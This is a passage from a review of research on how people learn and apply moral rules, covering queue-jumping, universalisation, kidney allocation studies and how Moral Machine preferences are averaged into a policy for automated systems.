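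The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes how Nichols and colleagues tested the idea. Participants saw examples of people breaking a rule and then judged new cases. If every example showed someone causing a bad result, participants applied the rule to other ways of causing it. They applied the rule to people who had failed to prevent the result only if the examples included such failures.

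### Expecting rules to be about acts

Participants must have started with a bias towards act-based rules, because they needed only one example to infer that a rule was act-based. The size principle alone can't explain this, since one example in the worked case favours the narrow rule by just 2 to 1.

*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) suggests that people learn this bias too. Most of the rules they come across are about acts, so they form an "overhypothesis", a belief about what rules are generally like. Someone who thinks act-based rules are four times as common as the wider kind will favour the act-based reading by 8 to 1 after one example.

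Ayars and Nichols taught people several rules and then a new one, to test whether the earlier rules affected how people interpreted it. Participants who had learned three rules against allowing a result were more likely to think that the new rule also forbade allowing it than participants who had learned three rules that forbade only actions. Learning three rules against allowing a result also had more influence than learning one. In the last study, participants who read about laws that punish people even for accidents became more likely to think that a new rule also covered accidents.

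These experiments show that experience can shift the bias, but not that experience created it, since people could be born with a bias that they later adjust.

### A test of the size principle itself

Partington and colleagues varied the size of the narrower hypothesis directly. They told 480 adults about an island home to two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. Some members of each group wore ribbons. Participants saw four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and learned that each was breaking a rule. They then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

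When the four offenders came from a group that made up 20% of the population, 28% of participants applied the rule to the other group, compared with 48% when the offenders' group made up 80%. The size principle predicts a difference in this direction, because four offenders in a row from a small minority would be a bigger coincidence if the rule applied to everyone.

But the effect was much weaker than it should have been. If the offenders are a random sample, the evidence favors the narrow rule by more than 600 to 1 in the first case and about 2.5 to 1 in the second. A learner with no initial preference would then give the wide rule a probability below 0.2% in the first case and just under 30% in the second. Partington and colleagues also found that people chose wide rules more often than an unbiased Bayesian model predicts, and they suggest that people are biased towards inclusive rules.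 Participants may also have doubted that the sample was random.

Seven- and eight-year-olds responded to the size of the group, but five- and six-year-olds applied the rule widely regardless of its size. This casts some doubt on the idea that young children learn subtle moral distinctions through the size principle, because Partington and colleagues also cite evidence that children have a subtle grasp of rules by age three. But judging proportions in a crowd of a hundred may just be harder than noticing that adults object more to acts than to omissions.

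### What a learned rule leaves open

These experiments show how people could acquire a rule against killing that doesn't also require them to prevent deaths, but not that such a rule determines anyone's answer to the footbridge dilemma. A person can know a rule and still weigh it against saving five lives. Many of the people who judged that pushing a man would break a moral rule did not think it wrong overall.

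The size principle also does little to help a learner infer whether a rule has a threshold. Suppose a child is deciding between an absolute ban on killing and a ban that lapses in catastrophes. The second forbids slightly fewer killings, so the size principle favours it. But if catastrophes account for one in a hundred of the killings that the absolute ban covers, fifty everyday examples favour the exception by only (100/99)⁵⁰, or about 1.65 to 1. The child's conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on her prior expectations or on what someone tells her.

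*Learning social rules* raises a different worry, about sticking too closely to the examples. Doing so makes sense when a rule is arbitrary, as many laws are. But we can ask what a moral rule is for, then extend or repair it to serve that purpose better, as legislators do when they close a loophole. The post raises the question of whether most deontological rules would survive this scrutiny.

May is more sympathetic but thinks that learning from what others call violations explains only part of moral learning. Many Americans, old as well as young, came to accept gay people after a child or friend came out. They seem to have noticed an inconsistency in their own views, which is very different from narrowing a rule to fit a sample of violations. May also points out that many familiar wrongs, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, are omissions or side effects, so a theory of moral learning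 also has to explain the wide rules that cover them.

### When people may jump a queue

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) used queueing, which has a familiar rule and familiar exceptions, to study how people decide that a rule doesn't apply. They wrote 25 short scenarios set in a deli, an airport or the queue for a bathroom, and analysed answers from 301 people, each of whom saw the scenarios for one location. In one, a customer who has dropped his spoon wants another without waiting. In others, a diabetic urgently needs sugar, or a traveller's flight leaves in three hours.

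Participants said whether jumping the queue was acceptable. They also rated how it would affect the person doing it, the first, middle and last people in the queue, and everyone waiting taken together. Finally, they rated how things would go if everyone in that situation did the same, and how likely the situation was. Asking for these ratings first made no detectable difference to whether participants found jumping the queue acceptable.

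Under a flat rule against jumping the queue, every scenario would be equally unacceptable, but approval varied widely. A more refined rule, that people may go ahead if they don't want the main thing the queue is for, also failed to match these judgments. Under that rule, the diabetic would have to wait, but a customer with a list of questions about next week's catering order could go ahead.

Awad and colleagues take the gradual variation in approval as a hint that people were not using a simple rule. But an approval rate of 60% could come from people who all have simple rules that differ in which cases they allow. The researchers acknowledge that people may disagree about what a queue's main service is.

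To represent the judgments formally, Awad and colleagues started with conditional preference networks, or CP-nets. A CP-net is a set of statements such as "if the meal includes meat, I prefer red wine to white, other things being equal". It needs no numerical weights, and the preference can reverse when the condition changes. But it cannot represent circumstances that nobody has a preference about, such as being at an airport, or estimates of how much a delay would hurt. They proposed SEP-nets, which add "scenario" and "evaluation" variables to handle these. A direct link from the scenario to the verdict represents quick rule-following, while a link through the evaluations represents someone working out the effects first.

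They used statistical tests to decide which links to draw. The effects on other people were related to the verdict, and the rating of what would happen if everyone jumped the queue had the strongest correlation. The benefit to the person jumping the queue had no reliable influence, which is surprising if people add up everyone's welfare. Verdicts at the airport differed from those at the other two locations, but this may not be an effect of the airport itself, because the reasons for jumping the queue also differed between locations.

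The resulting network can describe exceptions that a CP-net can't, but Awad and colleagues do not report how often it predicts a person's verdict. They also conclude that people sometimes treated the rule as inviolable, because in some cases outcomes had no relationship to verdicts. That is weak evidence, since a test can miss a relationship that exists.

### What if everybody did that?

The question that best tracked the queue verdicts comes from earlier work on universalisation. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) propose that people sometimes judge an act by imagining what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. The words "felt free" matter because a test that imagined everyone doing the act would rule out becoming a dentist. Society would collapse if everyone became one, but everyone already feels free to and few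 people want to.

In the main story, twenty people on holiday fish in a lake. A new hook would let John catch more fish. A few people could use it harmlessly, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. John asks the others about it. In one version, nobody else wants the hook. In the other, everybody wants it, but they have all decided not to use it because they worry about the fish. In both versions, John knows that only he will use it.

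Suppose that each user gains 1 and that everyone loses 3 if the fish die out. The actual result of John's using the hook is a gain of 1 in both versions, so somebody who weighs actual outcomes should approve in both. Universalisation instead compares nobody using the hook with everybody who wants it using it. If only John wants it, the total is 1. If all twenty do, it is 20 − 60 = −40. Levine and colleagues turn the comparison into a probability with the logistic rule:

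P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ[U(0) − U(*n*)] + β))

Here *n* is the number of people who would use the hook if they felt free to, U is total utility, τ sets how strongly judgments depend on U, and β captures any general leaning towards yes or no.

In the experiment, 76% of people approved when nobody else was interested and 44% when everyone was. Because the others' refusal might have suggested a social norm against the hook, a second experiment kept their refusal the same and varied whether widespread use would harm the fish. Approval was 93% when it wouldn't and 51% when it would. The number of interested fishermen still mattered when John ran a tour boat and had no stake in the fish, so people were not just thinking of his interests.

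These results come from people who accepted the premises. Levine and colleagues excluded 39% of participants in the first experiment and 42% in the second for failing control questions.

They then asked each person about six different numbers of interested fishermen. Of the participants, 55% always approved, 18% never did, and 27% changed their answer, mostly around the number at which the fish would die out. For this last group, the formula fitted better with other participants' ratings of the outcomes (an AIC of 609) than with an idealised version in which utility drops suddenly (621). The AIC measures fit and penalises extra parameters, and lower is better. The comparison supports universalisation for about a quarter of the sample.

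Someone who tells John not to use the hook seems to be obeying a constraint, because she forbids a harmless act that would benefit him and applies the ban to everyone. But if she universalises, she reaches her verdict by adding up outcomes in an imagined world, and she would lift the ban if fewer people wanted the hook. The 18% who never approved may have followed a fixed rule, or they may have thought that even one hook would do harm, as about 15% of the people who rated the outcomes did.

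Universalisation is less helpful in the footbridge case. Levine and colleagues observe that nobody needs to ask "what if everybody did that?" to see why punching someone is wrong. In a separate experiment, participants judged the question a convincing explanation in 77% of responses about wrongs like overfishing, compared with 52% for wrongs like hitting someone. For wrongs like hitting, they accepted the simpler explanation that the act harmed someone in 90% of responses.

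### Logical rules from Moral Machine answers

A more direct way to look for rules is to treat each answer as a logical statement and search for a ranking of considerations that makes all of a person's statements true. George and Ozaki (2025) develop this approach in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, using the Moral Machine as an example. Suppose someone would save one adult and four children rather than two adults, three children and three dogs. Strict priority for children, then adults, then dogs explains the choice. So does a rule that counts humans first and breaks ties by the number of children, because both groups contain five humans and the first has more children. As long as the groups are small, suitable weights would give the same answers as either ranking.

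Now suppose a second person makes the opposite choice and saves the group with the dogs. No ranking can satisfy both people. George and Ozaki look for a "middle ground" that keeps as much as possible of what people said. Each statement in it must follow from somebody's answers, and it must not contradict any single answer. Here they remove the dogs, which leaves the weaker statement that one adult and four children are at least as good to save as two adults and three children. This follows from the first person's answer, and the second person could accept it if she wants to save as many living creatures as possible and then as many children as possible.

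Ozaki and others published an earlier version of the idea in 2024, in which they used if–then rules and also considered the Moral Machine. George and Ozaki prove that with preference statements there may be no middle ground, or several incompatible ones.

Their method resolves disagreements between people but assumes that each person's answers are consistent. Real visitors sometimes click the wrong button or change their minds, and one such answer can mean that no ranking fits all of a person's answers. A logistic model treats that answer as noise. To apply strict rankings to real data, a researcher would need to add an error rate or look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers.

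### Rules as shortcuts to an agreement

*Contractualist Moral Cognition* points out that universalisation, which makes a rule depend on outcomes, also resembles asking what everyone could agree to. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues build a general theory on that resemblance. They argue that morality helps people with conflicting interests find arrangements that benefit everyone. Ideally, people would negotiate each time, but they rarely have the time or information, so they use methods that need less of both and usually lead to a similar result.

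The agreement they have in mind need not maximise total welfare. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would not agree to it. A standard solution from bargaining theory, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of their gains. Each person then gets five tokens, worth $5 to the first and $10 to the second.

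On this view, people save effort by imagining the negotiation instead of holding it, and by settling on a reusable standard instead of bargaining over each case. A rule against taking other people's things is such a standard, and adding up everybody's welfare is another shortcut. Rules and weights therefore both approximate the same ideal. People should set a rule aside when they can see that those it protects would agree to an exception, such as a colleague who wouldn't mind your borrowing some coffee.

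The main difficulty is that real agreements depend on bargaining power. Levine and colleagues concede in a footnote that some people have little or none, but many of us think they still have basic rights. A rule that protects these people is hard to explain as an approximation of a bargain they could never have struck.

The footbridge case raises a related problem about when the bargaining takes place. Suppose six people know that five of them will be on the track and one on the bridge, but not who will be where. Each has a five-in-six chance of surviving if pushing is allowed and a one-in-six chance if it isn't, so they should all agree to allow it. Once one of them knows he will be on the bridge, he has a strong reason to refuse. The theory therefore needs to specify what the parties know before it can predict whether people will push. Levine and colleagues do not claim that it explains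 all of morality.

Recent tests offer this theory some support. In two stories, people relied less on rules when the stakes rose, and in another study about a third of participants switched from a rule to imagined bargaining. But people could think more carefully at high stakes without thinking about agreements. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) also treats ethical theories as efficient strategies for people with limited time and information, but its ideal is the largest total welfare over time. Both theories imply that people will sometimes abandon a rule when more thought is worth the effort. To tell the theories apart, researchers need cases like the ten tokens, where the largest total differs from the likely agreement.

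### Rules and weights on the same answers

None of these studies tested a rule model and a weighted model on the same unseen answers, so they don't show which is more accurate overall. Such a comparison would have to account for the models' complexity, because a flexible model can fit almost anything. Researchers have also inferred rules from people's choices between kidney patients.

The logic of the size principle also applies here. Suppose a visitor answers thirteen Moral Machine dilemmas and keeps the car on course every time. In one model, she follows a rule of staying on course and slips 5% of the time. Under this model, her answers have a probability of 0.95¹³, or 51%. In a second model, staying on course has an unknown weight, and any chance of staying from 0 to 100% is equally plausible before we see her answers. Averaged over those chances, the probability of thirteen stays is 1/14,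 or 7%. Her answers favour the rule by about 7 to 1 because it made the more specific prediction.

The rule's advantage disappears quickly if she makes exceptions. With two swerves the evidence still slightly favours the rule, but with three it favours the weight by more than 3 to 1. If the modeller had expected many people to put enormous weight on staying, even thirteen stays would hardly favour the rule.

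A defender of the rule can add exceptions, but each one makes the rule more complicated and needs its own evidence. "Don't jump the queue" becomes "don't jump the queue unless you have dropped your spoon, or need sugar urgently, or have come to fix the oven". A weighted model produces exceptions without listing them, whenever the benefit is large enough, including some that an absolutist would reject.

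Universalisation and imagined bargaining offer a third way to handle exceptions, by deriving them from the reasons for having the rule. With only two free parameters, the formula for the fishing hook predicts how the number of interested fishermen at which the ban appears will change with the number of hooks the lake can bear, which a list of exceptions could not do. But the evidence comes from cases about fishing, queues and painted doors, and a rule against killing may not allow exceptions under the same conditions.

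## Kidney allocation: repeated choices and interviews

Visitors to the Moral Machine almost never saw the same dilemma twice, so their answers can't show whether they would have stood by them. Studies of kidney allocation help to answer that question. A respondent reads a few facts about two patients, such as their age, drinking and number of dependent children, and picks who should get the only available kidney. Researchers can show her the same pair again days later, and can also ask her to explain her choices.

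Neither choice kills anybody, so a ban on killing doesn't apply. The constraints that might matter here are about which facts may count. Someone may think that a hospital must never favour parents over childless people, or that waiting time should decide who gets the kidney unless two patients have waited equally long.

### From choices to a kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and an algorithm chooses among the possible swaps. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, looked for a way to let ordinary people's judgments influence that choice. They asked 100 people which attributes ought to count and kept the three most popular: age, health-related behaviour and general health. Their question gave age as an example, which probably made people more likely to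 name it. With two levels of each attribute, there were eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, and 289 other people judged every pair.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, past cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, past cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
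| 70, light drinker, past cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, past cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing patient *i* over patient *j* is *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). This is the same logistic rule, with each score equal to e raised to the patient's utility. The model predicts that people will choose the first patient over the second 1/1.236 = 81% of the time. As Freedman and colleagues point out, this doesn't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important as saving the second.

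If everyone put age first, then drinking, then cancer, the four young patients would take the top four places. The actual order departs from this only once, where the healthy 70-year-old who drinks little beats the 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has had cancer. A weighted sum explains the exception easily. In a version of the model that adds up penalties, being old costs about 2.4, heavy drinking 2.0 and past cancer 1.2, so the young patient's two drawbacks together outweigh the old patient's one. (The printed scores for this version seem to be out of line with the patients beside them. Matched by profile number instead, they give the same ranking as the table.)

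But these are averages over 289 people. If 45% of them always put age first, 35% drinking and 20% cancer, the 70-year-old would still win that comparison by 55% to 45%, even though nobody weighed one factor against another.

Freedman and colleagues had not asked anyone whether two patients of one kind outweigh three of another, so their algorithm gives the number of transplants strict priority over the scores. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores to choose among the solutions that reach it. In simulations, the most favoured kind of patient got a kidney nearly twice as often as the least favoured, whereas without the scores every kind got one about 62% of the time. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, made hardly any difference, so the tie-breaking depended on the order of the patients rather than the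 exact weights.

### The same question on another day

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, in a different order each time to make them harder to recognise. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, each of the six appeared twice per session.

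One of these pairs split opinion almost evenly. The first patient would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependant, has waited five years and is underweight. The second would gain 20 years, has no dependants, has waited three years and is obese. The second could also work more hours after the operation.

On three easy pairs, people gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Someone tossing a coin would score a little over 50%, so 86% shows less consistency than it seems to. Given how much people varied, two randomly chosen answers from the same person to the pair above would differ about 19% of the time.

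Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. People spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers to this pair that went against their usual choice, and 9.1 seconds on the rest.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs. On average, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. For comparison, they simulated respondents who always followed a strict ranking: longest wait, then most dependants, then most years gained, and so on. Even these consistent respondents produced models that agreed on only 89% of pairs, because 60 answers are not enough to determine a model precisely.

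Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the 89% comes from simulated answers without noise, and a person with fixed weights would also fall short of it if her answers were noisy. A simulated respondent with fixed weights and a realistic amount of noise would have been a better benchmark.

Many of the same researchers then ran a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. Each patient had eight attributes. On the repeated pairs, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when more attributes conflicted. Models of the same person also agreed less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

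The researchers split people at the median on two measures, how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and how well their session models agreed. This produced four groups:

| | Session models agree | Session models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Answers stable | 147 people | 49 people |
| Answers unstable | 55 people | 153 people |

Both groups with stable answers came to rely more on their single most important attribute as the sessions went on. The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models used many attributes throughout. The 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable kept changing how much weight they gave each attribute. Models fitted to each person's own answers made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for this last group than for the most stable group.

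People who completed all five sessions also rated how much each attribute had influenced them. The ratings differed most from the fitted weights among people with stable answers, who seemed to use few attributes but called more of them important. They may have misjudged what influenced them, or both results could be accurate: a person who gives years of life strict priority and uses dependants only to break ties could truthfully call both important, even though dependants would have very little weight in a model fitted to her choices.

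### What people say they do

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States as they worked through three choices between two patients, to find out how they reached their decisions. Half simplified an attribute before using it, for example by applying a cut-off. One considered only whether a patient had any dependants, because they thought the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because they had learned that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

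Several interviewees ignored small differences. One compared years of life gained first and looked at dependants only if the years were close, much like the rule Tversky proposed. Others gave each patient points for every advantage. The importance of one attribute could also depend on another, as when dependants mattered only if the patient was young enough to have small children.

No weighted model can reproduce the habit of ignoring small differences. Suppose someone ignores a gap of five years of life or less, and then favours whoever has waited longer:

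| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 |
| B | 15 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 5 |

She prefers B to A and C to B, because the gaps in years of life are small and she decides by waiting time. But she prefers A to C, because a gap of ten years is too large to ignore. If each patient had a total score, B's would have to be higher than A's, C's higher than B's and A's higher than C's, which is impossible. A modeller who fits weights to her answers will treat at least one of these choices as a mistake.

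Yet when the interviewers showed people five descriptions of ways to decide, many said that adding up priority weights came closest to what they did. They could say which attributes weighed more, but not by how much. This suggests that people think of themselves as weighing even when they use rules of thumb, but the evidence is weak because many confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

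In the interviews, people also excluded some reasons from consideration. Almost everyone volunteered that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count. Some who worried about fairness to childless patients would consider whether a patient has dependants only to break ties, if at all.

Four of the 20 changed their minds about an attribute while explaining their choices. One had said that the hours a patient could work shouldn't matter, but then found that they did, as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed doubt about their decisions, and some wanted more information about the patients. If such people make different assumptions about the missing details on different days, their answers may change without any change in their principles.

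### Simplifying first, comparing second

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model to capture habits like these. An "editing rule" first transforms each attribute, for instance by turning the number of dependants into "none" or "some", or by making each extra year of life count for less than the last. A second rule then compares the patients, often by adding up each patient's edited values and applying the logistic rule. The model learns the editing rules from each person's choices, and the rule for one attribute can depend on the patient's other attributes.

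Suppose patient A has one dependant and would gain 15 years, while patient B has three dependants and would gain 12. With a weight of 1 per dependant and 0.2 per year, the totals are 4 for A and 5.4 for B, so a linear model gives B an 80% chance of the kidney. If having dependants is instead worth 2 regardless of how many there are, the totals become 5 for A and 4.4 for B, and A has a 65% chance.

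Cousins and colleagues report that their models predicted people's kidney decisions as well as or better than earlier models, and also showed which editing rules a person seemed to use. Where the accuracy is only equal, people's choices don't favor the new models over the earlier ones, and the argument for the new models is that they resemble how people say they decide.

The model is also limited in what it can show about moral constraints. Its cut-offs determine when an attribute counts, not when a moral rule gives way. After editing, the additive version still lets enough of one attribute make up for another. It also cannot produce the circle of preferences among A, B and C, because it edits each patient separately and then compares totals. The general framework includes other ways to compare the edited patients, such as counting advantages or going by the most important attribute, but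 one of its axioms excludes a person who sometimes chooses in circles and sometimes doesn't.

### Leaving it to a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed two groups 15 pairs of patients. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient from each pair, while the 62 in the other could also "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney".

| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin |
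|---|---|---|---|
| Had to pick | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People who could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient did so 30% of the time. If they had been forced to choose, about 71% of those coin votes would have gone to the more popular patient, assuming the two groups were alike. Indifferent people would have split about evenly, so most people who wanted a coin flip probably leaned one way and were reluctant to act on it.

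McElfresh and colleagues turned several possible reasons for this reluctance into models. Each model assigns a score to choosing A, choosing B and flipping the coin, and the probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score. In one model, people flip when the two patients are nearly equal in value. In others, they flip when neither patient seems a good enough choice, or when both have very strong claims. Flanigan and Si's idea of conflict combines near-equality with strong claims on both sides.

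The most interesting model for the study of constraints assumes that people will choose a patient only if that patient is better in every respect. The score for choosing A is A's advantage on whichever attribute is worst for A. Suppose A is ahead by 3 on age and behind by 1 on drinking, and flipping the coin scores 0. Choosing A scores −1, choosing B scores −3, and the probability of flipping is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or 71%. If A's advantage on age rises to 10, A still scores −1 and the probability of flipping rises slightly, to 73%. In the model based on near-equality, the bigger advantage would make flipping much less likely. Researchers could therefore test whether people refuse to trade by increasing one patient's advantage on a single attribute and seeing whether they still flip the coin.

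However, some people may choose a coin flip because they are quite certain that a lottery is the only fair way to decide between two lives, not because they are undecided.

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared people's answers with those of language models, which hardly ever chose the coin. On 14 pairs without that option, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for eight models released in 2024 and 2025. They also found that the models combined competing considerations differently from people. The models' more uniform answers would fit a strict ranking and a weighted model with very little noise equally well. Each model answered 60 times, whereas the human answers came from many different people, so the 17% reflects disagreement between people as well as individuals' own inconsistency.

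### Noise, conflict or preferences made on the spot

The simplest explanation of the changing answers is noise around stable weights. Under the logistic rule with β at 1, a person whose totals for two patients differ by 1.8 will pick the one with the higher total 86% of the time, even if her weights never change. Such noise should change answers most often when the totals are close. On the controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues found that answers were more stable when a person's fitted totals were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Someone who answers erratically gets small fitted weights, which could make every choice look close, but the researchers had rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size to make them comparable.

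A person who always goes by waiting time, by contrast, should almost never change their answer when one patient has waited longer. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six repeated pairs. More than five may have followed a rule, though, because anyone who completed every session saw these pairs 120 times in total, and a rule-follower who slipped 2% of the time would have only a 9% chance of answering all 120 without a slip.

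Conflict between principles would explain why people were slower when they went against their usual answer, and why so many who leaned towards one patient still preferred to flip a coin. But people who weigh considerations against each other should also slow down when the totals are nearly equal. Interviewees' doubts are better evidence of conflict, because they came with reasons on both sides.

Some people also seem to form their preferences as they go. The interviewees who changed their minds did so while explaining their answers, and the people with stable answers in *Moral Change or Noise?* narrowed their attention over the sessions. Keswani and colleagues note that this narrowing could mean that people had worked out what they cared about or were just tired. Choices alone can't show which. Comparing repeats within a session with repeats several days apart would at least separate noise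 from lasting change, because noise should produce as many reversals within an hour as across a week.

In the close cases, noise around fairly stable priorities is enough to explain most people's reversals, though a minority really changed their minds. Those priorities need not be weights, because a rule can also produce reversals. Someone whose rule is to ignore small differences has to decide whether five years of life is small, and if she is unsure, she may say yes on Monday and no on Thursday while following the same rule.

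## Combining many people's choices into one policy

A carmaker or a hospital may need a single policy even though people disagree about what it should be. One proposal is to fit a weighted model to each person's choices and average the weights. This produces a compromise among people who weigh considerations. If some people hold an absolute constraint instead, the average depends on the number the modeller uses to represent that constraint.

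### Averaging 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, combined 18.3 million Moral Machine decisions by 1.3 million visitors into one policy. They fitted a separate weighted model with 23 features to each visitor's decisions, then averaged the weights across visitors to get one summary model. A car facing a dilemma would use this model to score each option and pick the one with the highest score. They intend the system as a last resort, for when the car cannot avoid an accident and the law does not settle what it should do.

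In their model, a voter's utility for an option is a weighted sum plus random noise from a bell curve, which gives choice probabilities much like those of the logistic rule. They prove that if one such model describes a whole society's preferences, the option with the highest weighted sum wins, or ties for first place, under any voting rule that treats all voters and all options alike and never penalises an option for rising in people's rankings. Plurality voting and the Borda count both meet these conditions, so the car's designers don't have to argue about which of these rules to use.

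The proof compares pairs of rankings. If option A scores higher than option B, then any ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. A rule that meets the conditions therefore can't select B without also selecting A. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends this theory to wider classes of voting rules.

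The guarantee applies to the imaginary society that the summary model describes, which may differ from the real voters. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted the summary to reproduce the voters' average distribution of rankings, but they found no straightforward way to compute the best fit, so they matched average utilities instead. To check the result, they compared the summary model's choices with a Borda count over the individual voters' models in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. So averaging rarely changed the outcome, at least in dilemmas like the Moral Machine's. But every voter's model already used finite weights, so the comparison could not show what happens to a ban.

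### Recording a ban as a number

Suppose 80% of people count a life taken as equal to 2 lives saved, and the other 20% forbid killing altogether. To average these views, the modeller has to record the ban as a number. If that number is 100, the average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 21.6, and the policy rules out killing one person to save twenty. If it is 10, the average is 3.6, and the policy calls for killing the one person.

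| How the policy is set | Lives saved must exceed | Kill 1 to save 3 | Kill 1 to save 20 | Kill 1 to save 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, ban recorded as 10 | 3.6 | refuse | kill | kill |
| Mean, ban recorded as 100 | 21.6 | refuse | refuse | kill |
| Mean, ban recorded as infinite | no limit | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Median | 2 | kill | kill | kill |

For the choice between one life and twenty, the outcome changes when the weight recorded for the minority's refusals passes 92, even though nobody's moral view has changed. An infinite weight would represent those refusals correctly, but it would also let a single absolutist among a million voters impose the ban on everyone. The median, by contrast, can ignore a large minority, since it would stay at 2 even if 49% of people forbade killing.

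The absolutists' answers can't determine the number, because refusals set only a lower limit on it. The same problem will often affect voters who do weigh, because Noothigattu and colleagues had only about 14 answers per voter to estimate 23 weights from.

The example also shows a limit of the guarantee. If 80% of voters favour killing one to save twenty, any rule that meets the three conditions must let that option win or tie. But under the summary model, with its weight of 21.6, the option loses and only about 5% of society would accept it. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that several models might summarise the voters more accurately than one. Using several could keep the absolutists separate from everyone else, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

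Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, discuss a more general version of this problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. A moral theory with few supporters can dominate an average because it assigns enormous numbers to its verdicts. They note that a theory that absolutely prohibits torture may give it a negative value ten times as large as any that consequentialism assigns. They also think that utility functions cannot properly represent deontological theories.

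### How minorities fare

One remedy for outsized numbers is to scale everybody's set of weights to the same overall length. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, assume this in their analysis of averaging. In the example above, scaling makes the arbitrary number almost irrelevant: the policy requires a killing to save more than 2.4 lives if the ban is recorded as 10, and more than 2.6 if it is infinite. But it would then kill one person to save three, so the minority's ban has practically disappeared. (The result also depends on the units. Counting lives saved in tens would raise the second figure to 4.5.)

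Feffer and colleagues study a population with two groups, each of which agrees internally. They ask how often the averaged policy sides with the minority when the groups disagree. If dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction, their geometry gives these results for a minority of 30%:

| Share of dilemmas on which the groups disagree | Share of those that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One sixth | 29.6% |
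| Half | 25.8% |
| Five sixths | 12.5% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and it does worst when disagreement is greatest.

These figures assume everybody reports their weights honestly. If people misreport them to pull the average their way, the majority can always find a report that cancels out the minority's. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable pair of reports, where neither group would gain by changing its own, the majority wins every dispute. When the groups are close in size and hold nearly opposite views, no such pair exists. Visitors to a website probably don't answer this strategically, but they might if they knew their answers would be used to program cars.

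Taking the median of each weight separately removes the incentive to misreport, but the majority wins every dispute even if everybody is honest. Feffer and colleagues also consider picking one person at random and adopting her preferences. This gives each group its fair share on average, and in the example it gives a ban a 20% chance of being adopted intact. Critics object that it leaves too much to chance. An absolutist may also reject a fair share, because a policy that matches her view in a fifth of disputes still leads to killing in the rest.

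### Adjusting the average to the situation

Szabo and Modgil object to averaging on different grounds, arguing that surveys leave out much of the context that matters in practice. In their example, a rescue robot can reach only one of two rooms in a burning hospital. One contains an unconscious patient, and the other contains insulin that could save many people if a military blockade continues.

The robot uses two moral theories, weighted by how many people support each. Under act utilitarianism, which has a weight of 0.6, the insulin scores 1 and the patient 0. The second theory, with a weight of 0.4, applies rules where it has them and otherwise calculates the consequences. Under this theory, the insulin scores 4 and the patient 3. The weighted averages are 2.2 for the insulin and 1.2 for the patient.

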